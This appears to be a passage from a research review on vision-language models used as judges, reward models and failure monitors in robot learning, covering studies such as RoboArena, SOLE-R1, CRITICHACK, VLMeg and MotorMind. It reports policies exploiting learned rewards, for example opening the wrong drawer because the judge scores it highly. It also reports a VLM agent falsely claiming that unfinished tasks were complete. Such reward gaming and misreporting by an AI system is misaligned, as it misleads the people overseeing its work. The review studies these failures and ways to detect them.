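In SOAR, a judge filters data that robots collect without supervision. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, had five robot arms practise tasks that a VLM called CogVLM picked from a list. CogVLM then judged from the final frame of each rollout whether the robot had succeeded. The researchers retrained the policy on its original data plus the accepted rollouts, and average success across ten scenes rose from 28% to 57%. The gain shows that the whole system works, but not how accurate the judge was or how much the filter contributed.

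How much harm a false acceptance does depends on how the policy learns. Suppose the robot fails to open a drawer and the judge accepts the rollout. A policy trained directly on instructions learns these movements as the way to "open the drawer". SOAR's policy instead learns to reach a goal image. In training, that goal is an image from later in the same rollout, so the failed attempt is still a correct example of how to reach the state the robot reached. SOAR doesn't retrain the separate image model that turns instructions into goal images.

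On six tasks, the goal-image policy improved from 33% to 58% with practice data from the same scene, and to 65% with data from all ten scenes. A policy trained directly on instructions rose from 0% to 32% with the same-scene data, but fell to 28% with the larger set. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the policies to the goal-image policy's denser supervision and greater tolerance of poor data, including wrong labels, though they didn't test the effect of wrong labels separately. A laboratory that trains directly on instructions should still use the stricter cut-off. It could also keep only the top-scoring rollouts of each task, since final scores worked well as a filter in Liang and colleagues' tests.

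### People comparing policies directly

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps people as the judges and spreads the work among evaluators at seven institutions, all using the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chooses a task and a scene, then runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

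An extension of the Bradley–Terry model turns these preferences into a ranking, allowing for differences in task difficulty and for policies that are better at some tasks than others. The evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies, and after each one Atreya and colleagues had them run the other five policies on the same task. All 4,284 rollouts together provided a reference ranking. RoboArena's rankings agreed with it better than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did, and they were already good after about 100 comparisons. The test somewhat favours RoboArena, because its own rollouts make up two sevenths of the reference and the rest come from the same tasks.

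Preferences also capture differences that a success rate misses. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. But letting evaluators choose the tasks makes it hard to test one factor at a time, such as the camera angle. The results also cover only one type of robot, and Atreya and colleagues haven't tested what happens if some evaluators deliberately give misleading answers.

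Every comparison still requires a person at the robot. *RoboColosseum* describes one way to reduce this work, which is to run more trials on pairs of policies whose order is still uncertain. A laboratory could use an automatic judge to find those pairs and reserve human comparisons for them. But if the judge's error rates differ between two policies, it can make a close pair look clearly separated, so some human comparisons should still go to pairs chosen at random.

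## Using the score as a reward

A judge's error rates on a labelled sample of rollouts may no longer hold when its score becomes a reward, because training changes the rollouts. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy makes a batch of attempts, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The algorithm has no information about the task except the score, so a failure that the judge accepts, such as the mug left on the rim of the sink, can become more common.

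### Two tasks on a real arm

Training on a judge's score can still work well. Lee and colleagues used their RoboReward judge to train a WidowX arm on two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling out a drawer. They started from a policy pretrained on BridgeData and gave it one reward at the end of each attempt. In separate runs, the reward was a grade from RoboReward, a grade from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, or a person's judgment of whether the attempt succeeded.

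| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. On the monkey task, the gap between RoboReward's 10 successes and the 15 with human rewards could be due to chance, but the gap between RoboReward's 10 and Gemini's 2 probably isn't. Google has since released two newer versions of its model, so the table is weak evidence of how well Google's current judges perform.

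The set-up also limited how far the policy could go wrong. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with up to 70 steps per attempt, so the policy may have made as few as 86 attempts. The training method, DSRL, leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it, so training mostly selects among movements the policy could already produce.

### When the score rises and success doesn't

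Gumbsch and colleagues show that training can fail when an unmodified VLM is the judge. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, and the judge often reported success while the arm was still lifting the nut. Over five training runs, the policy's reward went up, but the policy never completed the task.

On this task's demonstration clips, the judge accepted 5.3% of unfinished attempts but only 0.6% of finished ones, so an unfinished attempt was more likely to earn a reward. The 5.3% false-acceptance rate alone would not have looked alarming.

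Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (*SOLE-R1*, 2026) ran a much larger test, with 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. Every policy started with random movements and had no demonstrations, no success labels and no reward except the judge's progress score. Their judge, SOLE-R1, is an 8-billion-parameter VLM that writes a short account of what has changed since the last moment and then gives a progress score. Policies trained with it reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini. Policies trained with Robometer or RoboReward had close to zero success except on a few tasks in one simulator.

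To find out why training failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared the highest progress score the judge gave with the highest true reward the policy earned. If the progress score is high and the true reward is low, the policy has exploited the judge. If both are low, the judge correctly gave the failure a low score, but its scores were too flat or noisy for the policy to improve from them. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly in the first way and SOLE-R1 mainly in the second.

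The second kind of failure is easier to tolerate because the score stays low, so the laboratory can see that training isn't working. An exploited reward produces the same rising curve as a successful run, and the laboratory can tell them apart only with an independent check.

Schroeder and colleagues also retrained SOLE-R1 with parts of its training removed. Its normal training data include simulated attempts with random mistakes added. When they trained it only on expert attempts and simple reversals of them, policies exploited the judge much more often. When they removed the written reasoning, training more often failed because the reward signal was weak.

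SOLE-R1's scores are still noisy. In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, it detected 49% of the moments when a robot lost progress, but only 15% of the losses it reported were real. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are well behind the models of late 2026, so the 24-to-seven gap in tasks may not hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### The wrong drawer

In these examples, measuring true success will reveal the problem. But *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where true success rises and the policy still learns something harmful.

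The simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made this mistake in 14.1%.

Luo and colleagues trained the policy on 5,040 attempts per run, with Robometer's success probability as the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies using RoboReward's grade, Robometer's published training recipe, or the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

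| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer's training recipe | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

After training on Robometer, the policy opened the right drawer in about 27% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 25%. A laboratory that tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training had worked. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, and rose again when Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more runs.

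Robometer's recipe adds another problem by ending an attempt as soon as the judge's success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer rollouts, the probability passed this threshold in 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes.

In a second study, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Training had mostly taught the robot to open a drawer, without teaching it which one. The extra wrong-object failures came mostly from attempts that had previously failed in other ways, of which 189 became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

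The effect carried over to a real robot. Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet and, without further training, ran each type of policy on a Franka arm for 120 trials.

| Policy on the real arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

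The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on the simulator's measurement (95% interval roughly 4 to 25). On the real cabinet, they opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one.

### Why the judge looked accurate

Robometer would have passed a standard test on this task, with an AUROC of 0.850 for separating successes from all failures in the starting policy's rollouts. But its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures alone was 0.539, barely better than chance.

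The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failed rollouts, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, most of which got nowhere. Robometer separated successes from these other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so

0.850 = (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914.

The easy failures make up 83% of the total, so the overall AUROC can be high even when a model does poorly on the hard ones. In the second study, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372), and its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

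Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts in which the robot opened the middle drawer. Its scores reflected whether the robot opened a drawer, but not whether it opened the one named in the instruction. Robometer showed the same weakness in RoboValue when the instruction named a different object.

### How training changes the mix of outcomes

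A short calculation shows why successes and wrong-object failures can rise together. Let *q* be how often the starting policy produces a particular rollout, *p* how often the trained policy produces it, and *r* its reward. Many training methods aim for a high average reward but penalise moving too far from the starting policy. In its simplest form, the quantity to maximise is

Σ *p* × *r* − β Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*).

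The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new frequencies are from the old ones. The number β sets the size of the penalty, so a small β allows more change.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one rollout to another can't improve the total. This means that *r* − β ln(*p*/*q*) has the same value for every rollout. If that value is *c*, then ln(*p*/*q*) = (*r* − *c*)/β, and therefore

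*p* = *q* × exp(*r*/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the new frequencies add up to 1. Each rollout's new frequency is proportional to its old frequency times exp(*r*/β).

For the drawer task, Robometer's mean reward was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. The mean over all rollouts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose that every rollout of a given type earns exactly its type's mean. With 1/β = 2, the calculation is:

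| Outcome | Old share | Reward | exp(2 × reward) | Old share × exp(2 × reward) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

The first two outcomes both become more common as the third becomes less common. Wrong-object failures only have to score above the average for this to happen, even if they score below successes. Most attempts score so low that the average is easy to exceed.

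As training gets stronger, the average reward rises. The wrong-object share grows until the average reaches 0.61, peaking at about 37% in this example. At 1/β = 50, the share has fallen to 15%, and nearly all the other rollouts are successes. So training with a judge that scores successes slightly higher would eventually favour them, but only after a long stretch in which the robot opens the wrong drawer more often than it did before training.

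Real rewards vary within each type, which can make strong training much worse than this. The result then depends on which type of outcome gets the highest scores. In the second drawer study, 13 of the 16 top-scoring rollouts were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also ran a version in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns, a restriction similar to DSRL's. In one of those runs, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Limiting a policy to movements it can already make therefore doesn't protect against this if some of those movements are mistakes that score well.

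The formula only approximates full training, which can also produce movements the starting policy never made. Luo and colleagues use it mainly to predict which outcomes will become more common, and less to predict by how much.

### Predicting the result before training

They tested such predictions on a second simulated task, in which the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. Next to it is a decoy cube, which is either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy chooses a cube by its position, so every stack of the decoy replaces a stack of the correct cube. The relevant comparison is therefore between these two outcomes, rather than an average over all attempts.

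Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues predicted in advance that training would increase wrong-object stacks only if the near-red decoy was in that position.

| Position of the correct cube | Decoy | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object stacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Yes | 20% → 69% |
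| Second | Near-red | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red and blue, in separate attempts | No | 18% → 0% |

In the second and third arrangements, success rose to 88% and 84%. The first and second arrangements differ only in which cube is where, so a laboratory that tested only the second would have concluded that Robometer was an excellent reward for this task.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that needs no training:

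1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the judge that will supply the reward.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the rollouts they could replace. In the drawer task that means all rollouts, and in the stacking task only the correct stacks. If the wrong-object failures score higher, expect training to make them more common.

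The check was right in all nine studies with full training, predicting an increase in five and no increase in four. Seven of the predictions were made before training. The check used between 120 and 512 rollouts each time, few enough for a person to label by hand, while one training run used 5,040. When Luo and colleagues later applied the check to videos of the starting policy on the real arm, the mean score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all rollouts.

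The size of the gap in step 4 doesn't reliably predict how much damage a reward does, at least when the rewards use different scales. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above the average with Robometer, 0.16 with RoboReward and 0.07 with Robometer's recipe. Yet training with each of the three led to 9 to 10 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training with the simulator's measurement.

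The check can't flag a mistake that the starting policy never makes, because there are no examples of it to score. It also depends on someone thinking of the right category in step 2. The same arithmetic should apply to a mug left on the rim of the sink or a product in the wrong basket, but Luo and colleagues tested only wrong objects. The nine correct predictions are limited evidence, because they come from two simulated tasks and mostly from one judge.

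### Repairing the reward

If the check predicts trouble, gentler training won't fix it. Luo and colleagues found that it only slows the increase. They also tried scoring each rollout twice, once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction naming the wrong drawer, and subtracting the second score from the first. The resulting score still ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

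Their fix removes the visible changes that led Robometer to give wrong-object failures high scores. After each simulated attempt, a program copies the simulator's state and puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started. It then renders the frames again, and Robometer scores the new images. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show both drawers closed, so the attempt looks like a failure.

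On the drawer task, this lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still scored 0.61. Three training runs with the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as those from training on the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done so much harm, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the real arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about equally often.

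A control experiment rendered the frames again without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures increased as before. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers.

The repair requires a simulator, since nobody can put the objects in a real recording back where they were. A program also has to identify the objects that the instruction names. The repair probably won't help when the robot puts the right object in the wrong place, because the program puts back everything except the named object.

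A laboratory that can label rollouts can instead train its own success classifier. Luo and colleagues trained a small one for the drawer task on 384 labelled rollouts, 91 of them successes. In the second drawer study, six training runs with this classifier as the only reward raised success by 15.8 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer, and did not increase wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's did no better than using the classifier alone. Some of the labelled rollouts came from policies that had already trained on learned rewards, so the classifier's training data probably included the mistakes that such training produces. The classifier would also need new labels for every new task.

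### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

Lee and colleagues found that training with more accurate judges produces better policies. They took versions of one judge from different stages of its training, along with the untrained model, and measured each version's error on held-out rollouts of three simulated tasks. They then trained policies with each version. The correlation between a version's accuracy and its policies' final success rates was 0.83.

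This doesn't contradict the drawer results. Robometer separated successes from most failures, and training on it raised the success rate. Lee and colleagues correlated accuracy with success, so their result doesn't show which failures became more common during the robot's training. Their judges also ranged from untrained to fully trained, so they differed much more than two good judges a laboratory might choose between.

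In the experiments with 24 noise patterns, Luo and colleagues compared two predictors of the change in wrong-object failures on the drawer task. How far these failures scored above the average correlated with the change at 0.80, while Robometer's AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10. Although this AUROC measures accuracy on the relevant kind of failure, it barely predicted the change because it leaves out the many low-scoring attempts that training replaces.

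Accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out poor judges before running the four-step check on the policy that will be trained. A judge that is safe for one policy may not be safe for another, because the average score depends on what the policy already does.

### Asking only about promising attempts

A policy that starts from scratch spends much of its early training making movements that don't appear in any judge's training data. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* describes VLMeg, a method from October 2026 that avoids sending most of these attempts to the judge.

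VLMeg first adapts a video generator using three to five videos of the task done correctly. At the start of each attempt, the generator uses the first camera image to produce a video of how a successful attempt might look. A small image model then compares each real frame with the later frames of the generated video. If no frame reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt gets no success reward and VLMeg doesn't call the judge, GPT-5.5. Otherwise, it sends GPT-5.5 the most similar real frame, along with the first frame and the last generated frame, and GPT-5.5 answers 1 or 0. Since successes are rare at first, the policy also gets a smaller reward throughout for following the generated video.

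A test on one task, closing a tap, shows why the choice of frame matters. When the arm was close to its position in the correct videos, the VLM judged every image correctly. When the arm was far from that position, the VLM recognised 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, a balanced accuracy of 50%. In a separate test, accuracy was 100% with reference images and 42% without them.

VLMeg did better than RoboReward, Robometer and three other reward models on all 12 simulated tasks. It also beat RoboReward, the only other model tested there, on three tasks with a real Franka arm, where people could step in during training. On the real arm, RoboReward had trouble distinguishing near misses from successes. Lee and colleagues reported a much better result for RoboReward, perhaps because their policy was already pretrained. The comparison favours VLMeg, which had demonstration videos and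 an extra reward that most of the other models lacked.

Without the GPT-5.5 judge, the policy could earn a high reward by copying the arm movements without moving the object as required. Without the filter, VLMeg queried the judge about the last frame of every attempt, which took more calls, gave less accurate answers and produced worse policies.

The filter would reject a valid solution that looks unlike the demonstrations. It also picks the frame that looks most like success, so a robot could put the mug in the sink, knock it out again and still earn the reward. An attempt with the wrong object may look similar enough to pass, and the published results don't count such failures separately. The four-step check would be a good test of VLMeg's combined reward.

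### Rewards for careless or unsafe behaviour

A policy can also learn to do the right task badly. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested whether reward models' scores match people's preferences about how a robot does a task. They measured how often each model ranked two RoboArena rollouts in the same order as the evaluator who scored them.

The three reward models were Robo-Dopamine, GVL running on GPT-5, and ReWiND, which learns from successful demonstrations and altered versions of them. Their judgments matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was to pick up and place an object. On tasks that used a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard, they matched on 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

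In one recording, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models give high rewards. In another, a robot pours nuts from a cup onto a plate and spills some, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising during the spill. Such rewards wouldn't train a policy to pour more carefully, and they might train it to pour carelessly if that is faster or easier. Tian and colleagues didn't train policies on these rewards, so they didn't test what a robot would learn from them.

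They argue that the cause is a shortage of recorded failures. To test this, they added examples of bad behaviour to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. Agreement on the hardest tasks improved, by about 10%, only when the prompt also included moment-by-moment scores for the bad rollouts.

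Tian and colleagues got those scores by having GVL score the same pair of rollouts ten times and keeping a set of scores that matched the person's preference. This needs only one human preference per pair, which is little enough work for a laboratory to try on its own recordings.

Another possible explanation is that the cameras didn't show enough. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these rollouts well without sensing the forces involved. But RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves, so they may have seen contacts and spills that the recordings don't show clearly. Having people who weren't there judge the same recordings would help separate the two explanations.

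### Before and during a training run

Liang and colleagues conclude that a judge has to be more accurate the more strongly a policy is optimised against the judge's score. They suggest first using a judge to choose among several candidate actions, to reject known kinds of bad behaviour, and to guide small, controlled updates to a policy, and only then using its score for full training. A judge that makes serious mistakes in the earlier uses isn't ready for the later ones.

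During training, people need to label some rollouts without seeing the reward and record the type of each failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong-object failures from 14% to 25%, as in the drawer task, a laboratory needs about 200 labelled rollouts from before training and another 200 from the checkpoint it is testing. With 20 of each, the typical size of a real-robot comparison, it would see about three wrong-object failures before training and five after, a difference too small to justify stopping training.

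## Monitoring robots at work and policies that improve

A judge that monitors a running robot has only the recording so far, and the robot has already moved by the time the judge answers. A false alarm interrupts good work, while a missed failure lets the robot continue from a bad state. If the policy keeps improving, the failures that the judge has to catch also change.

### Judging an unfinished attempt

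A score designed for finished attempts can be useless while an attempt is still in progress. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used both of Robometer's scores to monitor 600 simulated attempts, half of them failures. The progress score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.779, but the success probability had an AUROC of only 0.514, close to chance. Early in an attempt, the probability of completion should be low whether or not the robot is on course.

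More accurate VLMs can also be slower. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked several VLMs 80 questions about whether a robot had completed a step. GPT-6 Astra got 82.5% right but took 8.7 seconds per question on average. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next got 65.0% right in 0.28 seconds. An arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel 87 cm while Astra answered and about 3 cm while Qwen did.

### How many false alarms a robot can afford

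Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when an alarm is worth acting on if the robot responds by stopping, resetting the scene and starting again. They measure all costs in resets and price time so that a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. In one of their simulated tests, the policy fails in 13.7% of attempts, and each failure runs to the time limit, which costs about 0.23. A perfect detector that stops every failure at once saves that amount. A false alarm costs about 1.24, because the robot needs a reset and has to do the task again. The false-alarm rate at which the savings and the costs cancel out is

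f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × (saving per detected failure) / (cost of a false alarm),

where p is the failure rate and d is the share of failures detected. For the perfect detector, f* = 0.159 × 1 × 0.227 / 1.24, or about 2.9% of successful attempts.

Real detectors must raise fewer false alarms to be worth using. One simple monitor raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress. It caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, which lowers f* to 1.0%. Its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms was worse than ignoring them. On the two strongest policies in the study, none of the four kinds of monitor was reliably better than never intervening.

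This result depends on failures doing little damage. All 262 failures in the study were simulated time-outs that broke nothing. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one more reset, and an immediate alarm prevented that damage, the tolerable false-alarm rate would be about 14% by the same calculation. A missed failure could do far more harm with a person nearby.

The robot's response to an alarm also matters. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 66 failures from many saved moments. Only 14 contained a moment from which the policy still had a good chance of success if it continued. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also back off and try again. Backing off and retrying instead of fully resetting cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but none of the monitors became clearly worthwhile on the strongest policies.

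### One model that acts and checks

MotorMind uses a single general-purpose VLM both to direct a robot and to check its work. Separate prompts give the model five roles:

- The planner splits the instruction into subgoals, each with a success criterion.
- The executor proposes a few short moves, such as 30 mm to the left, which ordinary control code carries out.
- The monitor watches while the robot moves and can call a stop.
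- The verifier compares the scene before and after, and decides whether the step happened.
- The memory role keeps notes for the planner and verifier.

A stop takes effect only between moves, so the robot finishes the move in progress. The system then reassesses the scene before it continues, retries or makes a new plan. The system can answer some questions from sensor readings without the VLM, such as whether the gripper has lost its object. In one real trial, the arm headed for a white bowl instead of the blue cube it was meant to pick up. The monitor flagged the mismatch, and the robot found the cube and completed the task.

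Without any training on the tasks, MotorMind succeeded in 66.7% of episodes on the standard version of LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks, and in 53.8% when the wording, objects, positions or goals changed. The best earlier zero-shot method that Li and colleagues tested reached 13.3% and 19.2%, respectively. On a real xArm6 arm, MotorMind placed small objects in a bowl or box in 95% of trials, including trials in which a person interfered. Replacing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GPT-6 Sol raised its success rate on the standard version of LIBERO-PRO to 83.3%, but the robot took longer.

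The simulator determines whether these episodes count as successes, so Li and colleagues could tell when the model declared an unfinished task complete. These premature claims were a major cause of failure, especially when the objects or the goal had changed. The largest cause overall was identifying the wrong object or location.

The verifier's prompt says that it doesn't have to agree with the robot's claim. Yet removing the verifier lowered success only from 66.7% to 60.0%, a difference of at most four episodes, which could be chance. One likely reason for the small effect is that the verifier is the same model looking at the same scene, so it can repeat the executor's mistake. Removing the ability to replan did much more harm, lowering success to 36.7%. In a separate test, doubling the time limit from 450 to 900 seconds lowered success from 66.7% to 50.0%.

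### Faster checks from the policy itself

A monitor can avoid the VLM's delay by reading signals from the policy. Sentinel, introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), combines one such signal with a VLM. It monitors policies that plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each new plan overlaps in time with the old one. If the plans keep differing where they overlap, the policy is probably behaving erratically. Since these policies choose partly at random, Sentinel samples many plans each time and compares the old and new distributions over the overlapping steps. It adds up the differences and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit set from successful attempts.

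This statistic misses a policy that steadily does the wrong thing, so a VLM checks for lack of progress. It gets the video so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. In a simulated box-closing task, GPT-4o called every attempt a failure when it saw only one image, but correctly passed 91% of the successes when it saw the video. It took 14 seconds on average to reply, which Agia and colleagues considered acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs an immediate response.

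In tests with a real robot pushing a chair, the statistic detected eight of ten failures and GPT-4o detected nine. Together they detected all ten and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The combination took 9.6 seconds on average to detect a failure, compared with 12.9 for GPT-4o alone.

*SAFE* (2025) uses the policy's internal features, the numbers its network computes just before choosing an action, instead of a VLM. A network of only one or two layers turns these features into a failure score. It is trained on whole attempts labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. In simulated tests, its AUROC averaged about 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.77 to 0.78 on new ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress probe is even simpler and needs only successful demonstrations. It uses the same kind of features to estimate how much of the task remains, then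 compares this with the usual figure for that moment.

| Monitor | Input | Data needed | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in Sentinel | Video and task | None beyond the prompt | 14 s |
| Robometer 4B | Video and task | Successful attempts, to set the alarm | 0.55 s |
| Sentinel's statistic | Planned actions | Successful attempts, to set the alarm | 0.4 ms, plus sampling the plans |
| SAFE | Internal features | Labelled successes and failures | 0.12–0.18 ms |
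| Progress probe | Internal features | Successful demonstrations | 0.026 ms |

The fast monitors are less general than a VLM, which can watch any robot through a camera. They need access to the policy's plans or features, and a detector trained on one policy's features can't be used directly on another's. The two approaches also miss different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors both features and actions, can overlook a policy that confidently stops or ignores the instruction, and the paper suggests adding a VLM for such cases.

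A fast detector can still warn late. When set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the quickest version of SAFE in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test caught 37% of failures by halfway through the episode and 72% by the end. The alarm setting also may not carry over to new tasks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a SAFE-style detector for 5% false alarms and measured a rate of 26.5% on held-out attempts. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that a change of conditions can also delay or suppress warnings.

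Published AUROCs for these monitors can overstate how well they detect failure, because failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones. In RESCUE's data, a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked only at the early part of each attempt, the AUROC of the simple movement monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637. The progress probe's score also depends on elapsed time, because the remaining work it expects keeps falling and any attempt that overruns gets a higher failure score.

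### When a better policy leaves harder failures

A fixed monitor can miss a larger share of failures as the robot's policy improves. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this coverage shift. In the paper's simulation, an arm has to put a 4 cm cube in a tray whose rim is 2 cm above its floor. In some failures, called hovers, the gripper is still holding the cube above the tray floor at the end. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, sees the final image from a low camera in front of the tray and answers yes or no. Its prompt, camera and cut-off stay the same throughout.

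The policy is a script with a few random settings, including the height at which the arm stops and whether it lets go. After every 100 attempts, a program fits new distributions to the settings used in successful attempts, and the next attempts draw from them. The simulator determines which attempts succeeded. One control never updates its distributions, and the other refits them to all attempts, including failures. Each version ran 20 times, with 500 attempts per run in the comparison.

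| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Accepted hovers, share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training made the robot better and reduced the number of missed hovers, but the judge now missed half of those that remained. Both can be true because

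accepted hovers per attempt = hovers per attempt × share of hovers accepted.

In the pooled counts, the untrained policy produced 1,592 hovers in 10,000 attempts, and the judge accepted 497 of them: 15.92% × 31.2% = 4.97%. After training there were 175 hovers, and the judge accepted 86: 1.75% × 49.1% = 0.86%. The first factor fell to about a ninth of its old value, which far outweighed the rise in the second. (The table averages the 20 runs, so its 50.0% differs slightly from the pooled 49.1%.)

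The judge misses more hovers because of the tray's rim. The low camera shows the gap under the cube when the bottom of the cube is above the rim, but when the bottom is lower than the rim, the rim can hide the gap and make the cube look as if it is resting in the tray. In a separate test with 40 scenes, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of the 160 above it.

Height explains most of the change in the judge's acceptance rate. The judge accepted 86% of the untrained policy's below-rim hovers and 6% of its higher ones. If those rates stayed the same, the trained policy's mix of heights would give an overall rate of 48%, close to the 49.1% observed.

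### No exploitation needed

In CRITICHACK, the policy learned from the judge's score, so training could favour the judge's mistakes. Here the judge's verdicts have no effect on training, and no hovers enter the training data. Guan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the script, which uses the same height setting for attempts that release the cube and attempts that keep holding it. As training lowers successful placements, it lowers the remaining hovers too. Some hovers always remain because the script caps the probability of release at 98%.

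More than half of the total rise in the share of hovers accepted came from refitting alone, rather than from learning to succeed. In the control that refits to all attempts, the success rate didn't improve, but the share of hovers accepted still rose by 10.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 15.4). The original heights are spread evenly between 4 and 50 mm, while the fitted distribution puts more of them below the rim. Selecting only true successes added another 8.6 points (1.4 to 15.8).

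The main result comes from one judge, one task and one camera in simulation, with between 4 and 15 hovers per trained run. Guan and colleagues also revised the experiment after seeing earlier results, so it isn't an independent confirmation. A neural policy might not link the heights of its successes and failures in this way. A small pilot with a neural policy produced only 3 hovers in 500 attempts, too few to test the idea. The arithmetic still applies beyond this experiment, because whenever training removes easily detected failures faster than hard-to-detect ones, a fixed judge will miss a larger share of those that remain.

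### The test that found no blind spot

Before these runs, Guan and colleagues had tested nine judges on 348 finished scenes from the tray task and a block-stacking task. They rendered each scene from four cameras, one low in front, one oblique, one directly overhead and one at the side, level with the table. Most judges saw all four views, so differences in their verdicts between views couldn't come from what the robot had done. Judges tended to accept hovers when they saw the oblique view, and cubes lying on the table behind the target when they saw the low front view.

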